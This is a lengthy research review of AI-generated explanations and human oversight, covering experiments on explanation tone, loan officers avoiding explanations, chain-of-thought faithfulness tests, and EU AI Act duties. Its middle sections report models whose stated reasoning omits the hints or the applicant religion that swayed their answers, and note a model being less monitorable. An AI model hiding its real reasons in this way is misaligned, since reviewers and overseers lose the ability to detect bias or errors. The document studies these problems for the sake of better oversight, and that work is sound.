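Language models can put the same reasons in almost any style. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) tested whether style alone changes decisions. Participants judged the same items three times, first with no explanation, then with a neutral one, and finally with the same content in a randomly assigned tone, such as formal, authoritative or humorous. A comparison group kept the neutral tone the third time.

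In the experiment closest to official decision-making, 215 people estimated how likely criminal defendants were to reoffend, on a scale from 1 to 10. The AI gave a score and a reason, and the tone of the reason varied. For a 51-year-old arrested for drink-driving, the neutral version cited age and a single earlier offence. The humorous version read "this person's more into knitting than committing crimes". People's risk estimates changed by similar amounts whichever tone they read (p = 0.95). Tone affected their confidence overall (p = 0.042), but no two tones differed significantly.

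Tone had no significant overall effect on how much 292 other participants wanted to see invented films. A third group of 338 people rated their agreement with statements on controversial topics, such as school uniforms, after reading an argument in favour. Tone did affect their agreement, which changed differently with the humorous version than with the neutral, formal or authoritative ones.

Before participants read the explanation in a new tone, they had already judged each item twice and read the same reasons once. Many had probably made up their minds, so a humorous or authoritative explanation could have a larger effect if people saw it first. Okoso and colleagues also measured how far answers moved, but not whether they became more accurate. Still, the result for defendants agrees with the income and school experiments by Marusich and colleagues, where persuasive wording did not make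 people follow the AI more than neutral wording did. An organisation would probably gain more by checking what its explanations leave out than by adjusting their style.

Participants also disagreed about the casual tone of the explanations of reoffending risk. One compared the explanations to talking with a colleague, while another found the tone unsuitable for such a serious subject.

### Reviewers who choose not to look

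Most of these experiments showed people the explanation automatically. In real software, reviewers often have to click a link to see it, and they may have reasons not to. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied this choice using real loans from a private American lender. He recruited 2,512 people online, according to Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*.

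The participants acted as loan officers and decided how to allocate an interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one borrower a low risk and the other a high risk. Participants chose whether to see the ratings and, in many versions, whether to see an explanation of them. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary, *Explanations on Mute*, reports that about 80% chose to see the ratings but only about 45% the explanation.

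Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, another summary of the research, reports that some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar only if the loan was repaid. Those whose bonus depended on repayment asked for the rating more often, but were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. They avoided it especially when they knew it might reveal that the AI had counted race or gender against a borrower. When Chan hid the borrowers' demographic details, or presented the explanation as purely financial, the bonus had less effect.

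People therefore seem to have avoided the explanation more because it might reveal something awkward than because reading it took effort. Someone who learns that the AI rated a borrower as riskier because of her gender has to choose between probably earning a dollar and deciding fairly, whereas someone who doesn't look can follow the AI's advice with a clearer conscience. When participants did see the explanation, learning that race and gender had contributed to the higher risk rating made them 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards dividing the money equally, an increase from about 18% to 26%.

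Unlike in most of the report's other experiments, the AI's prediction may have been accurate when participants overrode it. Those who rejected its advice were giving up expected profit for fairness, and a measure of accuracy would count some of their decisions as mistakes. Outsiders also took fairness seriously. When they could fine loan officers who had followed a biased recommendation, they imposed fines 51% higher on those who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

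The bonus also worked differently here than in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where people earned money for right answers and checked the AI more carefully when they could earn more. A repayment bonus rewards profit, so it encourages people to look at the risk rating but gives them no reason to look for discrimination. A bank that pays its officers this way cannot count on an optional explanation to expose unfair lending.

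In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when fairness was not at stake. Participants considered a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the applicant had been out of work for two years. They stated how much they would pay to learn whether the employment gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the applicant had spent those years earning a professional certificate.

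This news makes the explanation more valuable, because the "high risk" label alone doesn't show whether the gap caused it. If it did, the AI treated a harmless fact as a sign of risk and the participant can discount its warning; otherwise the warning stands. Yet the amount people would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6% after they heard about the certificate, apparently because they thought they already knew enough. After a short tutorial on how the two pieces of information fit together, it rose by 23.7%.

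Of the experiments on private knowledge, this one best supports giving reasons. In the hiring experiment with Gemini, reasons led people to neglect what only they knew. Here, a single fact about what caused the verdict shows the reviewer how to use that knowledge. The difference may be that Gemini's text was an argument for a decision, whereas this explanation only identified what had caused the label. The explanation also has to be accurate. If it cited the employment gap but something else had caused the label, the loan officer would dismiss a warning that deserved attention.

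### Reliance that builds over time

A half-hour experiment can miss what happens to reviewers who use a system every day. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbots that gave people instructions, an answer, or both. In a later article, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola explains that direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

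Spatola's result counts against both bare verdicts and narratives. He compared direct answers with guidance on how to do the task, which left people to reach the answer themselves. A bare verdict is a direct answer, and a narrative that defends a recommendation also supplies one. A screener who sees only "reject" may stop opening the applications after a few hundred good verdicts. Bare verdicts had an advantage in the MIT Solve experiment, but its participants each judged at most 30 applications, which gave them little time to form such a habit.

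INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports a similar pattern in a study of chess students. Students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked learned less than half as much as students for whom the system decided when to give it. The students with on-demand help knew they were relying on it too much, but still used it more and more. Practicing chess differs from reviewing loans, but both depend on skills that people keep up by using them.

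One possible remedy is to tell reviewers where to look without telling them what to decide. Leaderonomics' *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes a study in which some players of a game received signals recommending an action and others received signals that only called for attention. Both groups did better than players without AI. The recommendations tended to replace people's own judgment, while the calls for attention encouraged more thought. One participant admitted of the recommendations, "I got lazy". The warning about odd layouts in the apartment experiment worked much like the calls for attention.

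Spatola recommends that public agencies test whether staff can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system. An agency could do this by occasionally slipping a case with a known wrong recommendation into the normal queue and comparing how many of these errors staff catch in their first week and after six months. Running this test with both bare verdicts and narratives would show whether an early advantage for either lasts.

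## Tests of whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A reviewer deciding a single case often needs only plausible reasons. If an AI recommends refusing a loan because the applicant's debts are too high, the officer can check the debts and decide whether they justify a refusal, whatever led to the recommendation. Faithful reasons, which correctly describe what produced the recommendation, matter more when one system handles thousands of cases. A biased model can give a plausible financial reason for every decision, and an officer who checks those reasons one at a time will not detect the bias.

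Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found a bias of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic. They gave it pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected one version and approved the other, citing the same debt-to-income ratio both times. It described the ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejection, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason. A loan officer would see only one version, and either explanation would be consistent with the file.

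One pair proves little, because the model might decide a borderline application differently on a second attempt anyway. The researchers therefore counted how often the decision flipped in each direction across 2,500 applications. If religion made no difference, the number of flips should be roughly equal in both directions. But the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

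Researchers used language models to suggest factors that might matter and to write paired versions of applications, then tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. A human auditor could easily miss some of the results. For example, the loan approval rate of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, was 4.4 percentage points higher when the application had a formal tone. To check their method, the researchers planted 40 secret biases in a model, and the method found 34 of them.

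Rewriting an application can change more than the intended detail, and a factor the explanation omits is not necessarily unfair. Still, nobody could detect a shift of four approvals in every 100 by reading explanations one at a time.

### Planting a hint

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) notes that a model's internal process may be too complex for researchers to determine. They usually run a narrower test, adding a cue that changes the model's answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

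Turpin and colleagues introduced this test for language models in 2023. They gave models difficult reasoning tasks and added cues to the prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert or a pattern in the position of the right answers. The cues changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step reasoning the models wrote before answering (their chain of thought) did not mention the cues.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used a four-step version of this test. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice biology question. The researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor with expertise in biology believes the answer is C, which is wrong. If the model now answers C, the hint has apparently influenced it. The researcher then checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the professor's opinion or argues for C as if relying on biology alone. The faithfulness rate is the share of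 answers that switched to the hinted option in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so length was not evidence that an explanation was faithful.

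### Results from 2026

Young tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not reliably more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. This increase does not show that models have improved, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader standard for what counted as an acknowledgment, and the model itself may have changed.

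The rate also depended heavily on the kind of hint and on how responses were marked. For the first measure in this table, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second measure counted any response with a telltale phrase, and a panel of three other models judged the rest.

| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
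|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden tags contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two measures differ most for the professor's opinion. Models nearly always mentioned it, but by Claude's judgment only about half the responses openly relied on it. A passing mention may be enough for a reviewer, since it shows that the model had seen an outside opinion.

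Some switches were probably accidental. In a sixth condition, Young changed only the position of the target answer, moving it to A, and models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were also accidental, and none of those responses mentioned the hint, excluding them would raise the rate from 35.5% to about 50%.

The most worrying result for human oversight is that, in a rough keyword count, the acknowledgments appeared in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Many products show only the final answer, so reviewers would miss most of these acknowledgments. However, the prompt just asked models to select an option, and asking for a full justification might have produced more acknowledgments.

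One remedy is to tell the model to report anything that might influence it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested this instruction on 11 models. It raised the share of trials in which they mentioned hints from 20.7% to 100%, but accuracy fell by 15.9 points and the models followed the misleading hints more often. They also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none.

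Mehta's figures need some caution. The 20.7% covers all trials with a hint, including those where the model ignored it and had no influence to report. The study detected acknowledgments by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", so a correct statement that there were no hints could count as a false report of one. When Mehta asked afterwards, models said in 99.4% of cases that they had noticed the hint. This does not show that they had deliberately left it out, because the question prompted them to look for one.

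The problem persists in the newest models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its reasoning is less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

### Incomplete reasons and false ones

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short text leaves out most of what happens inside a model, but the steps it includes may still have contributed to the answer.

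One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning mattered. In many settings, the answer changed for more than 20% of the explanations that had failed the hint test. For some models, more than half of those explanations passed another test, which makes the model unlearn individual steps.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked small models for many explanations of the same answer. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one explanation mentioned the professor rose to almost 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the others. Some increase is inevitable, because a model that mentions the professor in one explanation out of ten has an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in hidden tags or visual markers, which suggests that limited space was not the only reason for those omissions.

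The distinction between a false explanation and an incomplete one matters to researchers studying how models work, but less to a reviewer, who normally gets one explanation. If religion changed the decision and the explanation does not mention it, the reviewer will not know in either case.

Another test, which needs no planted hint, uses pairs of questions whose answers should be opposites. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) applied it to several models. Asked whether India's Ajay River was south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no, giving as its reason that India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it usually answered no again, arguing that places on different continents are not meaningfully south of each other. The model seems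 to have been biased towards "no" and to have produced an argument to fit, although the wording of a question may also affect which facts a model recalls.

Across 4,834 pairs, the share with a systematic contradiction ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning first. In the Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to acknowledge 75% of the hints that influenced its answers. Because results for the same model differ this much between tests, a faithfulness rate means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

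A more practical test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures this as a difference:

simulatability gain = accuracy of predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it

The observer sees the model's answer to one question, with or without its explanation, then predicts its answer to a similar question. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations improved these predictions for both people and language models, although the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions. An incomplete explanation can therefore still give people accurate information about the model, but one that leaves out religion won't help anyone predict the model's answer when only the religion changes.

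### Three sources of prose

Rationales that read alike can be connected in very different ways to the recommendations they explain. When a language model explains its own verdict, as GPT-4 did in the MIT Solve experiment, the explanation can be plausible without matching what produced the verdict. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such an explanation is unlikely to reflect genuine introspection.

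A second model can instead turn feature scores into sentences. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name, built with GPT-4o, that starts with SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. If a house's 2,090 square feet of living space has a SHAP value of 16,382.07, the system might write that the space increases the predicted price by about $16,400. Another GPT-4o prompt then grades the text on accuracy, completeness and style, so that the software can show the original chart instead of a poor narrative.

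This makes the prose much easier to check, but only against the scores. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) automates the same comparison by extracting each input's rank, sign and value from the text. If they all match the table, its program reports that the narrative is "100% faithful to the SHAP table". The table may still leave out how the inputs worked together in the model, and rewriting the narrative cannot restore that information.

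Errors can also enter during the translation. With only basic instructions, Explingo's narratives got full marks for accuracy. After the researchers added five hand-written examples to improve the style, the average fell to 78%. Some of the low scores arose because the grader could not verify words such as "larger" without knowing the usual size. A more serious fault is in one of the hand-written examples, which explains a prediction that a pupil will fail partly by saying that "we have seen that male students tend to be more likely to fail". The SHAP value shows that being male lowered this prediction, but it doesn't show how boys in general perform.

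*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* found that models reported at least 90% of input values correctly, but sometimes reversed the direction of a value's effect. In a German credit dataset, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, but it sounds like a disadvantage and some models described it as one. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support an adverse decision, models sometimes invented a reason. The stronger models mostly avoided the mistakes that affected some social groups more than others.

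A prose explanation can be exact when it restates an interpretable model. Rudin prints in full a set of rules that rivals COMPAS, the American tool for predicting rearrest. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

"The model predicts arrest because the defendant is 22 and has two past offences" is therefore a complete and faithful explanation. A fixed template can produce it without a language model, so there is no risk of invented reasons. The rules also show that a 19-year-old man with no record gets a worse prediction than a woman of the same age with no record. Anyone can find this effect of sex by reading one line of the rules, whereas finding the effect of religion in Claude Sonnet 4 took thousands of paired applications.

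### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it could replace the black box. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the reviewer does not know which cases.

This argument works best against explanations that imitate a whole model. A statement about one decision, such as "you would have qualified with $1,000 less debt", can be exactly true without imitating the model. Rudin objects that such a statement still doesn't help someone combine the model's output with outside information. For example, COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge who can't see the calculation may not know to consider it separately.

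An explanation can also predict a model's output well while naming the wrong cause. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race. A second model could imitate its predictions using race, and someone could then wrongly conclude that the first model rated a defendant high-risk because he was black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made a similar mistake when it concluded from its own approximation of COMPAS that the tool depended on race.

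Complicated models also increase the risk of data-entry errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their data, and a judge who sees only the score cannot spot it. Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least requiring organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternative is.

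Rudin disputes the usual reply that interpretable models are less accurate. She calls a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly for tables of meaningful variables such as age, income and past offences. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%, and being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and improve its predictions. This is good evidence that organisations should try a simple model first. It doesn't guarantee that a simple model will be accurate enough for a different problem, and Rudin accepts that some fields may need a black box, though she had not come across such a field.

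The case is harder to make for images and free text, because a short list of rules can do little with raw pixels or words. Rudin acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images, but maintains that designers can build some forms of it into neural networks without losing accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey, claims that interpretable models can solve even the most difficult computer-vision benchmarks. An interpretable network may show which known examples an image resembles, but a person cannot work through its whole calculation as they can with three rules.

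Funding applications are harder still, because the important facts are spread through pages of prose. As a partial solution, a language model could extract specific facts, such as whether the venture has a prototype, and a published rule could combine them into a score. Reviewers could check each fact against the application and trace exactly how the rule produced the score. The extraction would remain opaque, and the rule might miss qualities nobody had thought to list.

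A faithful explanation also does not by itself make people better reviewers. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing a model's formula did not help people spot its mistakes.

### Using reasons that may not be the real ones

Reviewers can still use an unfaithful explanation as a list of claims to check. The second answer about the salt flat makes a bad argument that readers can catch, even though they can't tell from it that Gemini leaned towards "no". Anyone with a map can see that a place in Argentina is south of a river in India, even though they are on different continents. Similarly, a screener who reads that a venture has no prototype can look for one in the application, whether or not its supposed absence led to the verdict.

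Treating the stated reason as the cause is riskier, as with the employment gap in Chan's loan experiment. An officer who thinks the reason is harmless but doesn't know whether it produced the recommendation should reassess the whole application instead of just crossing out the reason.

Even that would not reveal the effect of religion on Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, because the officer would have only one version of each application. The lender would have to test for it separately, by submitting pairs of applications that differ in a single detail and comparing the results.

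## Deployed systems, expert opinion and the law

A lender can submit paired applications to learn how its system behaves, but this doesn't show what loan officers do with the system's advice. Researchers can learn that by watching staff work. Two field studies observed child-welfare workers and hospital radiologists who received AI advice without reasons. Both predate language models that could write a convincing rationale, but they show in detail how professionals handle a black-box recommendation.

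### Child-welfare workers and a faulty risk score

Workers on a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20. Two statistical models used public records to estimate each child's chances of being removed from home and of being reported to the hotline again. The worker saw the highest score for any child in the report. If any child's score for removal reached 18, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

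Some of these scores were wrong because faulty database queries returned zeros where the county held real records. A family with a long history could therefore be scored as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, so they overrode about a third of the labels despite needing approval each time. When the label resulted from a wrong score, they overrode 43%. If they had overridden a third of all the labels at random, they would have overridden about a third of the wrong ones too, so the higher rate suggests modest discernment.

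The workers did much better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the investigated families and opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the extra investigations were worthwhile, although the evidence relies on the same agency's judgment and excludes families it never visited.

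The score came without reasons, but the workers had heard the call and could open the county's records on the family's earlier contact with child welfare, criminal history and much else. The tool was using a faulty copy of these records, while the workers had the originals. They had also learned to do the job before there was a score.

A worker who found several earlier investigations in the file would have wanted to visit the family whatever the score, even without noticing that it was wrong. The figures therefore can't distinguish workers who spotted an error from workers who gave the score little weight. Workers did give it some weight, since they investigated 71% of the cases that a correct score would have labelled mandatory, up from 58% before they had the tool.

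A "wrong" score here means one that differed from what the models would have produced with the right data. Even a correctly calculated score can be inaccurate about a family.

De-Arteaga and colleagues consider what might have happened if the tool had shown its inputs. A worker who saw a zero for earlier reports when the file contained several might have discovered the fault. But workers might also have trusted the tool's summary and stopped opening the file. Both outcomes are plausible, and the study provides no evidence for choosing between them because no worker saw any reasons. The researchers also ask whether people hired after the tool's arrival, who had never worked without a score, would correct its errors as well as these workers did.

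### Radiologists and three unexplained tools

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) watched radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital make more than 1,000 diagnoses over ten months, beginning in January 2019. In each department, the radiologists formed their own opinion and then looked at an AI tool's result, which came without reasons and usually differed from their opinion.

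| Diagnosis | What the AI showed | What radiologists could check it against | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Circles around suspected nodules | Detailed CT scans from several angles, and older scans | Examined each circle and often changed their diagnosis |
| Breast cancer | Shapes marking suspected cancers | Mammograms, older images and medical history, with under three minutes per patient | Dismissed most disagreements after a brief look |
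| Children's bone age | An age in years and months | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images | Looked at the same images again and rarely changed their estimate |

When the AI tool showed one lung radiologist three circles he had not expected, he zoomed in on each, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call this checking "AI interrogation". It took extra time, but the lung radiologists thought it was worthwhile because the tool sometimes found nodules they had missed.

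None of the three tools gave explanations, so the lack of them cannot account for the difference between departments. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the difference depended on whether the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other material they could examine. The first two columns of the table suggest that it may also have mattered whether the output showed radiologists where to look. A circle on a scan does this, even though it gives no reason. An age of "11 years 8 months" doesn't, and its precision puzzled the radiologists because their textbook went up in steps of a year. But the breast tool also marked locations, and radiologists with more than 100 patients a day mostly ignored it.

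The bone-age radiologists are the best example of people who wanted reasons and had a use for them. They trusted some bones more than others, and one said she would probably disagree with the tool if it was relying on the wrist. Developers could have added a map of the areas that mattered most to the algorithm, but the hospital's version did not include one. Such a map might have shown her whether the tool was relying on the wrist, but it might have done little for accuracy, since heat maps recovered only a small part of the accuracy that hospital clinicians lost when they used a biased model.

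The study can't show that the lung department used AI well and the other two used it badly, because the researchers did not have full information on what later happened to patients. Ignoring a tool that marks a lot of harmless tissue may be sensible. In one case, though, a breast radiologist recalled a patient because of a spot the AI had not marked, and a colleague judged the spot benign after a second set of images. The patient might have avoided the extra appointment if the radiologist had followed the AI, but a radiologist who always did so might have missed cancers.

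Neither the county nor the hospital had a comparison group that received the same advice with reasons. The three hospital departments differed in the disease, the images and the time available, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. To create a comparison group, the county would have had to show the tool's inputs to some workers and not to others, for similar calls. More recent research on people in their own occupations has come closer to such a comparison, but the sleep scorers' explanations contained no prose, and few of the MIT Solve screeners were Solve's own staff. There is therefore little direct evidence of how narratives affect staff who use them every day.

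### What experts say about explanations and oversight

Many experts have firmer views than this evidence supports. In 2025 MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked an international panel of academics and practitioners whether they agreed that effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems. Seventy-seven percent of the panel disagreed or strongly disagreed. Most of them saw explanations and oversight as complementary.

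Some panellists argued that explanations help reviewers directly. Yan Chow, of the software company Automation Anywhere, said that without explanations, a disagreement between a person and an AI pits human intuition against a black box, and neither learns from the other. This fairly describes what happened with bone ages. Rainer Hoffmann, of the energy company EnBW, said that others use explanations too, such as developers who need to fix a system and regulators who need to check it.

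The 77% who rejected the statement did not necessarily think that explanations help reviewers catch mistakes. A panellist could reject it because applicants deserve reasons, or because developers need them, and still expect a narrative to make reviewers more compliant. The panellists were also chosen for their work on AI, and their answers do not measure reviewers' performance. One member, Douglas Hamilton of Nasdaq, observed that people look for explanations that match their gut feeling or expertise, which differ from the computational explanations AI systems often give. Language models can easily write explanations of the kind people look for.

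*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues, more philosophically, that doctors who disagree with an AI can judge whether to keep or change their own opinion if they understand how it reached its recommendation, and that they become better doctors in the process. The exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues gives this some support, because people learned more from explanations that compared the AI's choice with a likely human one than from ordinary explanations. But the argument depends on explanations being faithful to the model, and a language model's rationale may not be.

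### The argument from tested performance

The philosopher Alex John London made the opposing case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding its effect on mood. They have good reason to, because trials and experience show that these drugs help. Many other treatments had convincing theories behind them but turned out to be useless. London concluded that careful evidence of a system's accuracy can matter more than an explanation of how it works.

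Marzyeh Ghassemi, who later worked on the skin-disease experiments, made a related argument with Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). A heat map can mark part of an X-ray without showing what in that part influenced the model. The doctor has to guess, and may assume that the model used whatever a doctor would have noticed. Ghassemi and her co-authors think explanations can help developers examine a model as a whole, but doubt that current methods can justify a decision about a single patient. They recommend thorough testing on varied groups of patients instead.

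This argument fits much of the experimental evidence, but a reviewer can also use test results. If a tool is right 95% of the time for adults and 70% of the time for children, a doctor who knows both figures has good reason to check the children's scans more carefully. The doctor could not learn about this difference from rationales that sound equally confident for every patient.

Test results have their own weaknesses. In published studies, the bone-age tool agreed with radiologists in more than 95% of cases on whether a child's development was normal. At the hospital, its estimate of the child's age roughly matched the radiologist's in only about a third of cases. Both figures can be true because a wide range of ages counts as normal, but the first did not prepare radiologists for daily disagreement. The head of AI research there thought that good performance made explanations unnecessary.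 The radiologists, who had to sign the diagnosis, were less content, and one asked, "How can you trust the machine that much?"

The Allegheny fault shows a more serious weakness of testing before launch. A test with correct data could not have revealed that the live system would later receive zeros. An organisation that relies on tested performance therefore has to keep testing after launch and check both the model and the data it receives. Average accuracy can also hide unfairness, such as the small effect of religion on Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions.

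If performance is the better guide, having a person check every recommendation may be a mistake. In an editorial described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), the physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar propose separate roles for AI systems and radiologists. Rajpurkar describes the present arrangement as "stuck between distrust and dependence". Their proposal is expert opinion, and it carries its own risk, because nobody may be checking when the AI fails on a case assigned to it.

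### Reasons owed to the person affected

London's argument is strongest when everyone wants the same thing, as when a patient and a doctor both want the right diagnosis. A bank and an applicant it has refused a loan may disagree about what counts as a fair decision. Knowing that the system is right 95% of the time is little help to the applicant, because someone in the other 5% needs to know what to dispute.

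*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people need explanations of decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and housing so that they can correct mistakes. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because its records show a debt that she repaid last year. She can send proof of payment if the refusal letter mentions the debt, but if it gives no reason, other lenders may refuse her because of the same error. This argument would hold even if explanations did not help reviewers, because the applicant knows things about her own life that the lender does not.

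Accountability is another reason to require explanations. An organisation that has to state its reasons commits itself to them, and a court or regulator can compare them with the law and with the organisation's other decisions. Many people also think that fair process entitles someone who loses a job or a home to an explanation, even when the decision was correct. Renato Leite Monteiro, a member of the MIT Sloan Management Review panel, said that explainability reflects values such as autonomy and due process, which go beyond its use in oversight.

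All these arguments depend on the reasons being true. If a language model mentions a debt because it sounds relevant, but the debt had no effect on the refusal, an applicant who proves that she repaid it gains nothing and may have spent weeks challenging the wrong point.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places separate duties on the companies that supply high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. High-risk systems include many that assess job applicants or borrowers.

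Article 13 requires the supplier to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The supplier must also provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and the measures for human oversight. Article 14 requires the system to allow the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

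Neither article requires a paragraph of reasons for each recommendation. A supplier might comply by providing a rationale, a display of the most important inputs, or clear information about when the system tends to fail. A fluent narrative could even work against Article 14 if it made reviewers less alert to automation bias. A right to information also does not ensure that anyone uses it. More than half of the loan officers in Chan's study declined an explanation.

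Article 86, as reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets a person affected by a decision ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's part in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the organisation based the decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure, and other laws can restrict it.

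The phrase "on the basis of" includes decisions in which a person had the final say. The explanation must cover the decision as well as the recommendation. If a loan officer rejects the AI's advice because of something the applicant said in an interview, a rationale the AI wrote beforehand would not explain the result. The lender needs a record of what the officer decided and why.

The AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed most duties for high-risk systems under Chapter III of the EU AI Act, which contains Articles 13 and 14. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The National Law Review (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among the uses covered by that date. Leaseurope (2026), the European leasing industry's association,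 gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The start date of Article 86, which gives a right to an explanation, is less clear. It was also due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 86* page places it in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus kept the Act's general starting date, except for provisions with dates of their own. This suggests the right may already apply. However, the right covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rules for classifying systems are in Chapter III. An organisation would be unwise to assume that it has until December 2027 to comply.

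### The ruling on credit scores

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified the right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European data-protection law that has applied since 2018. A mobile-phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. An Austrian court noted that the information she received suggested her credit was good.

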